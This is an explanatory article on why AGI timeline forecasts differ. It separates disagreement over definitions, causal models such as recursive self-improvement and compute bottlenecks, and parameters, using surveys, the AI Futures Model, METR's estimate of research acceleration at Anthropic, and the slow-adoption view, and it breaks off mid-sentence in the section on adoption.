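# Disagreement about mechanisms and disagreement about dates in AI forecasts

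## What an arrival date for AI contains

An AI timeline forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability or change the economy by some amount. The usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do the intellectual work that people can do. Heads of AI companies, academic researchers, economists and amateur forecasters all publish such forecasts. Some people think AGI is already here, while others expect it next century. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about what drives AI progress and what holds it back, and partly because they are predicting different things.

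An *arrival date* is the date by which a forecaster expects a stated AI event to happen. Forecasters usually give it as a median (the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened) or as the probability that the event will happen by a certain year.

### Current dates and the events behind them

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50% in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In October 2026 his co-founder Demis Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years off, which means roughly 2028 or 2029, as Kanchwala noted in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Taken at face value, the two forecasts are at most a year apart.

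Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts concern different events. According to The Decoder's summary of the interview, Legg described minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare feats such as developing new scientific theories or composing symphonies, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed what he calls the Einstein Test, which would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity on its own. Almost no human could pass that test. Hassabis's event is therefore close to Legg's full AGI, and a system could meet Legg's standard for minimal AGI while falling far short of Hassabis's.

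The two men's dates are further apart when they refer to the same event. Adding three to six years to Legg's 2028 date for minimal AGI puts his date for full AGI between 2031 and 2034, later than Hassabis's 2028 or 2029. This estimate is rough, because Legg gave minimal AGI only even odds of arriving by 2028. Still, it shows that the headline dates are a poor guide to who expects faster progress.

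A third date is already in the past. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president Greg Brockman told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Within two weeks, Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. In an essay they had just signed, Legg, Hassabis and their Google colleague James Manyika reserved the term AGI for a system with every mental ability that people have, and wrote that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks.

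Brockman and Legg disagree mostly about what should count as AGI. Both were talking about the present, so different expectations of future progress cannot explain the dispute. OpenAI defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, and Brockman left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. The company once had a more demanding definition, which Fortune (2026) paraphrased as an automated system able to do all economically valuable work at least as well as people. Brockman also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the single big moment he once predicted. If he is right, any single date for its arrival is partly a convention.

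Forecasts that give the same number of years can still refer to different events and dates. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicted at Davos in January 2025 that AI would surpass nearly every person at nearly every task in two to three years. Kanchwala compared this with Hassabis's forecast, also two to three years, and pointed out that their definitions differ. The forecasts also start from different dates, so Amodei's window closes in early 2028, before Hassabis's opens late that year.

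### The four parts of a date forecast

A date forecast has four parts, and two forecasters can differ in any of them.

The *event definition* is the exact condition that must hold for the event to count as having happened. A good definition includes a test. Under Legg's, an AI system must pass a suite of all the typical human cognitive tasks, and then teams with full access to its workings must fail to find a weak point after months of searching. If a system reached that level in December 2027, nobody could confirm it until well into 2028, so a forecast of minimal AGI "by 2028" should specify whether the date refers to reaching the level or confirming it. *A Definition of AGI* goes further toward measurement, addressing the lack of a concrete definition with a framework for quantifying how close a given system is to human-level cognition.

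The *causal model*, or *mechanism*, is the forecaster's account of what drives or limits progress and how those factors affect one another. Most accounts belong to three families. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI does the research that produces better AI, so each advance helps produce the next. In *diffusion*, inventions spread slowly through firms, institutions and habits, so the world changes long after the technology exists. The third family involves *bottlenecks*, which are inputs or steps, such as chips, electricity or laboratory experiments, that hold back the whole process however fast everything else becomes. Many forecasters hold more than one of these views.

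*Parameters* are the numbers in a forecasting model: how much progress is still needed, how fast it is happening now, and how strongly AI tools speed up research. Two people may agree entirely on the mechanisms and still disagree about these numbers.

*Remaining uncertainty* is everything the forecaster cannot settle. It includes events outside the model, such as a war or a new law, and doubt about the right parameter values. It also includes doubt about whether the model is right at all. A careful forecaster spreads belief over several models and averages:

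$$P(T \le t) = \sum_m P(m)\, P(T \le t \mid m)$$

Here $T$ is the arrival date, $m$ runs over the candidate models, and $P(m)$ is the forecaster's confidence in each one. Within each model the forecaster also averages over the plausible parameter values. The published date is usually one number taken from the curve on the left, and readers cannot work backwards from it to the terms on the right.

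Hassabis's revisions in 2026 show how much a date alone leaves out. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years. In May he said four years or sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). By June his estimate was three to five years, give or take a year, and by October it was two to three. The April, June and October figures come from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*. Kanchwala cautions that other outlets cite different earlier figures, including longer ones from February. Based on the figures given here, the latest date in his forecast moved from 2031 to 2029 in six months.

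The dates Hassabis has given don't show which part of his forecast changed, so a critic could not tell from them which part to dispute. His definition probably stayed the same, since he has long asked for the full range of human abilities. He may have changed his model, having come to believe that AI speeds up its own development more than he had thought. Or he may have kept the model and, after a run of good results, lowered his estimate of how far AI still has to go. In April he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck of the moment, but he attached no number to that mechanism. 澎湃新闻 lists the progress of his drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, among the grounds for the October revision, which suggests evidence about capability but leaves the mechanism open.

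### Capability dates and impact dates

A *capability date* is when AI becomes able to do something, and an *impact date* is when the effects of AI doing it become visible in the economy or daily life. Most public AGI dates, including all of those above, are capability dates, though listeners often take them for impact dates.

Isomorphic Labs is an example of the gap between when an AI capability arrives and when people benefit from it. In February 2026 the company published a technical report on its drug-design platform. It claimed more than double the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, an earlier system for predicting the structure of molecules, on the hardest cases of predicting how a drug-like molecule binds to a protein. 澎湃新闻 reported that, as of October, the company planned to file its first application to test a new drug in people and begin its first human trial by the end of the year. Trials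 of a new drug commonly take years, and many drugs fail in them. A forecaster who had predicted the February date exactly would therefore still know little about when patients will benefit.

Hassabis makes claims about both capability and impact. His estimate of two to three years is a capability date. In June he also said that AI would have ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, fitting a century of change into a decade. This claim about impact needs a separate model that covers regulators, factories and habits as well as research, so someone could accept his capability date and still doubt that the change will fit into a decade.

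Definitions based on economic value blur this line. OpenAI's older wording, about a system that *can* perform all economically valuable work, describes a capability, although it defines that capability in economic terms. A company could in principle build such a system without changing how any office works. There was a small gap between capability and use when Astra launched. OpenAI restricted the first release to a limited set of enterprise customers, and Fortune warned readers not to expect the model's ability to operate a computer to reach every office overnight. The arguments about slow adoption concern how long such gaps last and whether they justify dates decades later.

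### How far wording alone can move a date

The best evidence that phrasing affects experts' forecasts comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and reported the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

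Each survey respondent received one of two nearly identical questions, chosen at random. One was about when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", defined as the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so both questions were about a capability date.

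For all tasks, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. For all occupations it reached 50% in 2116.

The survey's forecast for full automation of labor is 69 years later than its forecast for high-level machine intelligence, when it should be no later and perhaps earlier. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation. Because the survey assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have held much the same beliefs about AI on average, so a difference this large has to come from the questions.

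Grace and colleagues did not claim to know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. The word "occupation" may suggest a whole person with responsibilities, clients and colleagues, while "task" suggests something that could be in a benchmark. Respondents may also have considered adoption despite the instruction to ignore it, since it is hard to imagine the last surgeon being replaced without thinking about hospitals. The order of the questions may also have contributed. People who got the occupations version first dated several particular jobs and then thought of one that would be among the last to go, which must have made them think about the hard cases. If so, the later date might be the more considered of the two. But it might instead just reflect how hard it is to imagine a profession ending.

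The 2023 forecasts are out of date, but the argument here doesn't depend on whether 2047 was a good guess. The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations has persisted while the dates have changed. It was over 70 years in the group's 2016 survey and about a century in 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, a year that included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast for all tasks moved 13 years earlier. The choice between "tasks" and "occupations" made about five times as much difference as that shift. Researchers who name the year in which an event becomes 50% likely also tend to give earlier dates than researchers who state the probability of the event by a fixed year.

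Anyone who lines up published forecasts and reads the spread as a measure of disagreement about AI is therefore partly measuring vocabulary.

### Equal dates from opposite models

Even if two forecasters accept the same definition, word for word, they can agree or disagree about the date for reasons that the date does not show.

We can measure progress in units of what the field now gets done in a year. Let $x$ be the progress made so far and $X$ the distance to the event. The steady forecaster thinks that the pace will stay the same and that the distance is 8, and so expects the event in 8 years.

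The feedback forecaster thinks that the event is much further off, at a distance of 20, but that every bit of progress speeds up the next. In this forecaster's model the pace is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 1 + \frac{x}{5}$$

It starts at 1, the same as today's, doubles once 5 units are done, and reaches 5 at the finish. To find the arrival time, add up the time that each small step takes:

$$T = \int_0^X \frac{dx}{1 + x/5} = 5 \ln\left(1 + \frac{X}{5}\right)$$

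With $X = 20$ this is $5 \ln 5$, or about 8.0 years, so the two forecasters give the same date. A survey would record a consensus, although they expect different progress along the way. After four years, the steady forecaster expects half the distance to be covered, and the feedback forecaster expects less than a third.

Swapping the assumptions around gives all four combinations.

| | Distance 8 | Distance 20 |
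|---|---|---|
| Constant pace | 8.0 years | 20.0 years |
| Pace with feedback | 4.8 years | 8.0 years |

Two forecasters who both expect AI in 8 years may revise that date differently when they see the same evidence. If there turns out to be no feedback, the feedback forecaster's date moves from 8 years to 20, and the steady forecaster's stays at 8. If strong feedback appears, the steady forecaster has to come down to 4.8 years, while the feedback forecaster feels confirmed and stays at 8.

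The table also shows how the definition of AGI affects forecast dates. If a distance of 8 represents minimal AGI and 20 represents full AGI, full AGI comes 12 years after minimal AGI at a constant pace, but 3.3 years after it with feedback. The choice of definition therefore moves the date by many years for people who expect steady progress and by only a few for people who expect acceleration. For the same reason, Legg's forecast of three to six years between minimal and full AGI gives some information about the mechanism he expects, but only when combined with an estimate of how much harder full AGI is.

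Doubt about the mechanism makes a median sensitive to small changes in confidence. Someone who accepts the distance of 20 but is unsure whether feedback exists has a median of 8 years at 60% confidence in feedback and 20 years at 40%. Neither median shows that this person expects either 8 years or 20, and nothing in between.

The example is much simpler than any serious model, and it makes the line between a mechanism and a parameter look sharper than it is. The 5 in the feedback equation is a parameter. Changing it to 10 halves the feedback, and the event at distance 20 then arrives in 11.0 years; with 2.5, it arrives in 5.5 years. As the number grows without limit, the feedback approaches zero and the equation approaches the steady forecaster's model. So whether two people hold different models, or the same model with different numbers, depends partly on how an analyst writes the equations.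 The analyst has to make that choice before measuring how much of the spread in dates comes from mechanisms.

People who share the feedback equation but disagree about that one number get different dates, 5.5 years and 11.0 years, from the same mechanism. Evidence on how much AI speeds up research could bring their dates closer. The steady forecaster and the feedback forecaster give the same date, but that evidence would make their dates differ.

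## AI research that speeds itself up

Many forecasters who give early dates expect recursive self-improvement. Their argument has three premises: AI can do AI research, more research labor brings faster progress, and each improvement speeds up the AI researchers more than the rising difficulty of the next one slows them down. Someone who accepts the first two premises but rejects the third will expect AI to speed up research without causing runaway progress.

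### Whether AI can do the research

AI has advanced furthest in programming, which is only part of a researcher's job. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, calculated how much an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic would raise a researcher's total output. It used Cobb-Douglas, a standard economic formula that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If programming took half of the researcher's time before AI, the formula gives $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8 times the research. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old. It also assumes no gain in the rest of the job, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, which limits the total gain.

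Critics of the argument think the parts of research that AI hasn't automated will keep limiting overall progress. Two of these critics, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research. Both sides agree that when AI automates one part of research, something else becomes the bottleneck and total progress speeds up only moderately. But Kapoor and Narayanan also think that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, and that an AI system can outperform humans on a test of programming problems and still be unable to replace a programmer.

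The reply is that the remainder is also a skill, usually called research taste, and that AI is learning it. Research taste means knowing which directions and experiments are worth the effort. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. Those results cover tasks with checkable answers, but much of a researcher's judgment concerns choices that nobody can check for months, so the hardest part of the first premise is still untested.

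### Whether more labor brings faster progress

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that more research means more progress. They point out that the number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years, yet one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. They cite a study of citations across 241 subjects, which found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more. A million AI researchers might therefore all work on the same few ideas.

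AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers that AI research is moving very fast by every measure its critics accept, and that conformity is a risk in any field. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. AI Futures Project accepts this, since exponential growth is also gradual. This addresses the objection about a sudden jump but leaves open the quantitative question of how much an extra researcher adds.

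### When improvement outruns difficulty

Let $A$ be the level of AI software, meaning how much ability developers get out of a given quantity of chips. Economists who study growth use an equation of this form:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

The left side is the speed at which software improves. $R$ is research input, roughly the number of effective researchers, and $c$ is a constant that sets the units. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is about the exponent $\lambda$ (lambda). If $\lambda$ is 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress; if it is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. A team of fixed size can keep up the same percentage growth forever if $\beta$ is zero, but its percentage growth falls as the software gets better if $\beta$ is above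 zero.

While people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does it, better software means more or better researchers on the same chips, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$. Putting $A$ in place of $R$ and dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is the number of times that software doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research input. Growth therefore accelerates if the ratio exceeds 1, because doubling the AI researchers more than doubles the software, which then supplies more than twice as many researchers. If the ratio is below 1, each round brings a smaller return than the one before.

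Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the last. Suppose the first takes a year and $\lambda$ is 0.6. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is then 1.5 if $\beta$ is 0.4 and 0.75 if $\beta$ is 0.8.

| Doubling of software | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| Fourth | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
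| Fifth | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| Total, for software 32 times better | 46 months | 81 months |

After two years the two cases are hard to tell apart, but they diverge later. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take less than six years at the higher ratio and about twenty at the lower one. At a ratio of 1.5, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, because it leaves out whatever limit would stop them. At 0.75, software still keeps improving, and growth in chips or staff, which the simplified equation ignores, would add to that improvement.

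Estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), took 0.4 to 3.6 as the plausible range, with a middle value of 1.2, based mainly on how quickly developers have cut the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer simulation, starts from how quickly research taste improves. With middling parameter values and only taste improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter.

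So on the evidence of 2025, the third premise is about as likely to be true as false. Two forecasters who pick 1.2 and 0.8 are close together, given how wide the ranges are, but they expect different kinds of future.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a laboratory had a hundred times as many researchers but no more computing power, most of them would be waiting to run their tests. This is the most serious objection to the second premise, and it also weakens the third.

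Economists describe the problem with the *elasticity of substitution*, written $\sigma$ (sigma), which measures how readily one input can stand in for another. Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing firm changes the ratio of its two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Let $L$ be research labor and $K$ the computing power available for experiments, set both to 1 today, and give them equal weight:

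$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

When $\sigma$ is below 1, $\rho$ (rho) is negative, so $L^{\rho}$ shrinks toward zero as labor grows. $R$ then approaches a ceiling of $(1/2)^{1/\rho}K$, which more labor cannot raise. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas case, $R = \sqrt{LK}$, and there is no ceiling.

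| Elasticity | Research input with 10 times the labor | With 100 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

Even without a ceiling, a fixed stock of chips can reverse the result of the last section. At an elasticity of 1, research input then grows only with the square root of $A$, which halves the effective value of $\lambda/\beta$. In the accelerating case, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and progress slows down. Estimates of $\lambda/\beta$ from past data need care for the same reason. Those data come from a period when research labor and chips both grew, whereas only research labor would grow in an explosion driven by software alone.

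The direct evidence on the elasticity is thin and contradictory. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it from the staff and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic calculation gave about 2.6, which would make chips a minor obstacle. When they adjusted for the growing size of the leading models, assuming that useful experiments must be run at close to full scale, the estimate fell to about zero, which would make chips a major obstacle.

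People who expect fast progress reply that better research taste lets a laboratory learn more from each experiment, and so from the same chips. They also reply that a laboratory with abundant labor can move toward research that needs less computing. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave this shift as one reason he expected faster progress than his own model projected. Neither reply shows how far such a shift could go.

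### A speed-up at Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

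METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that share because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers. This may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

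Faster progress alone wouldn't show that AI is causing it. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models come from a new training method that people could have developed without much help from AI. But reasoning models first appeared in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they are a less natural explanation for a further jump after October 2025.

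If AI did cause most of the jump, it must be boosting researchers' labor by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, divides capability growth into two sources, better software and more computing power for training. If software used to supply half of the growth and the growth of training compute hasn't changed, software has to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. If software supplied two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up. In a Cobb-Douglas formula that weights experiments and labor equally, the labor boost must be the square of that, or 4 to 9. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, the boost has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates a boost of roughly 10, with wide uncertainty.

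Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the boost at about 12 times, which fits. Other reports are lower. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent thought AI tools had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times, and METR suspected that even these answers were too high. The reports cover different people at different dates, but six months of AI progress and the advantages of working at Anthropic seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 2 and 12.

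Cotra's calculation also assumes an elasticity of 1. At 0.5 and equal weights, no quantity of AI labor could more than double research input, which would make a doubling of overall progress from labor alone almost impossible. If an increase in labor caused Anthropic's acceleration, that acceleration would therefore be evidence against a low elasticity. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes that labor was the cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the explanation, but Tadepalli thinks a larger supply of computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If he is right, the elasticity could still be low.

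### The AI Futures Model

The model that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 combines most of these pieces. It tracks *effective compute*, the computing power used to train an AI model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The external inputs are the growth of a leading company's chips and human workforce, and the authors expect both to slow. Data is not a separate input, and the implicit assumption is that it improves along with the software.

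The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire programming staff. The original version dated this milestone by guessing what *time horizon* full automation would require and extrapolating the trend to that point. Time horizon, a measure from METR, is the length of programming task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes with a given reliability. In the simulation, AI already speeds up coding before it reaches the milestone. Faster coding allows more experiments, which yield better software. Better software raises effective compute, which further improves the AI's coding.

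In the second stage, after the Automated Coder, research taste becomes the main driver of progress. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes all human researchers obsolete. How long this takes depends on how good the AI's taste was when coding became automatic, how quickly it improves, and how much the shortage of experiment compute slows progress. Coding help matters less and less during this stage because writing experiments faster is no use if there aren't enough chips to run them.

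In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The first milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The second is superintelligence, which exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the typical professional. Whether this stage takes months or stalls until more chips arrive depends mostly on whether, in the growth equation, research taste improves fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find. The forecast is the spread of results from many runs of the simulation with different parameter values.

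The authors then adjust the model's forecast by hand. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. He gave a 10% chance that it would come by mid 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085.

### The earlier model and titotal's criticism

The simulation replaced a simpler one that the group had published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. That June, a pseudonymous critic, titotal, published a long attack on the earlier model. One of titotal's main objections was to its "superexponential" option, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

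A curve like that reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. Today's level of ability then hardly affects the date. An AI with a horizon of 15 minutes would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 37 months, and an AI with a horizon of 15 seconds would get there in 43. If every doubling took 5 months, the weaker AI would be two and a half years behind. The early date came largely from the choice of curve, titotal argued, and the curve matched past measurements poorly when run backwards.

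Lifland accepted some of the errors and corrected the model. In July he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he attributes the change to the corrections and to evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He and his colleagues kept the superexponential curve. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, and that the horizon must then be infinite. This is a fair argument that the curve will turn upward at some point, but the forecast date depends on when it turns, and the argument gives no reason to expect that this decade.

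With the new model, the group's central estimate for a superhuman coder, a milestone close to the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model left out the rising difficulty of research, so if AI doubled the pace of research, software growth doubled permanently. This amounts to setting $\beta$ to zero in the growth equation, which guarantees acceleration whatever the value of $\lambda$. A bug also accounted for part of the two years. Treating experiment compute as an input, slower growth in chips and staff, and revised parameter values each added about another year. The group says these changes to the model shifted its estimate more than new evidence about AI did.

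The rebuilt model still has a milder form of the problem titotal pointed out. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one of the new model's 33 parameters, which determines whether the time horizon grows superexponentially, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler alternative has 8 parameters.

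By August 2026 the AI Futures Project listed this sensitivity among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons. It added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put the uplift at 2, so the gain above normal speed was 1. He expected the gain to double every 5 months and the Automated Coder to arrive when the uplift reached 20. Growing from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. All three methods gave similar dates. The group found this encouraging, though it had chosen the parameter values for each method and admits that it may have leaned toward its existing views.

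The August version also included the time needed to retrain a model before it can benefit from a new idea, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### How the authors' dates moved

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is named for the year its authors thought most likely. They later added a note that their medians were somewhat after that year. The two differ because a forecast with a long tail of late dates has its most likely year before its median. The medians below are for AGI, defined as Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

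| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Thomas Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| April 2026 | about mid 2029 | about mid 2033 | not given |

Asterisk reports that the later dates of November 2025 reflected events since publication as well as the improvements to the model. Over the winter, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Their AGI medians moved earlier by a similar amount. This time the changes were mostly due to evidence. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 4 months where they had assumed 5.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought full automation would need from 3 years to 1.

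In August the dates barely moved, but the authors made clear that from then on they were forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Earlier forecasts had been vague on this point, and some of the authors had assumed this while others had not.

Five days after METR's findings at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. Their probabilities that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. The more confident authors' medians for that milestone therefore fall in 2027, in line with the *AI 2027* scenario, although they had spent 2025 moving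 their forecasts later.

The group reads METR's report as implying that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. The group then kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, and their median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The dates were later when the simulations also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations, of research taste or of how much of its research Anthropic had automated, mostly pointed to the second half of 2027. One based on staff reports of their productivity gave mid-2028.

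Filtering of this kind is sound if the model is right and the world is one of its unlikely cases. But a result with odds of less than 4% is also a reason to suspect the model. The authors do suspect it, and they considered several hypotheses about what it had got wrong without reaching a strong conclusion. Their new dates also inherit the weaknesses of METR's estimate. If the overall acceleration was 1.4 times, the figure with all developers included, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone accounts for an acceleration of about 1.3 times.

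Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with them over the following weeks. His main objection, which would hold even if the 1.7 were exact, is that METR studied progress toward automating AI research. People with late dates usually reject a later step, from a superhuman researcher to an AI that outdoes experts in every field, which the AI Futures Model treats as one more milestone of the same kind. They expect that step to wait on things outside the laboratory, such as data from fields where nobody has collected any. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. They add that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does start to improve itself.

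## Slow adoption as a reason for later dates

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Kapoor and Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, puts AI's transformative effects "on the timescale of decades". They think a technology changes the world only after people have built products with it, learned to use them and rearranged their work around them, so they would expect a long wait even if AI took over AI research tomorrow. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so they don't doubt that its effects will be large.

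Later that year, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) tried to clear up some misreadings of the essay. Interest in the essay had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, and they suspected that some readers had come to agree with them because the model was disappointing. They thought this was a misunderstanding, because their slow timelines are based on the expectation that impacts will be slow however fast capabilities advance. Neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should therefore change whether readers agree with them.

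Their forecast is therefore a loose impact date. They say they are describing the median outcome, but they attach no probabilities to it. They tell people from the *AI 2027* team that the world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045.

### From a method to reorganized work

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route into four stages. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns them into products. The last two stages are both part of diffusion. In early adoption, people and firms start to use the products, and in adaptation, they change their routines, organizations and laws to suit. In an example from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, the language model is the method and a code editor with AI in it is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and the last stage is "extreme personalization", which presumably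 means software made to fit each user.

Each stage has different limits. Researchers' tendency to work on the same popular ideas limits invention, and so does missing data. Companies keep much valuable knowledge secret, and employees never write down much of the rest, such as how their office actually gets things done. A model can't learn either kind of knowledge from public text.

Innovation takes time because a method that works in a test may be too unreliable to sell. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam leaves out most of what lawyers do and rewards memorized knowledge, which language models are good at. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their makers had to test each improvement on real roads, where mistakes can kill. DeepMind's AlphaZero, by contrast, took a few hours to learn to play chess better than any human,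 because it could practice against itself.

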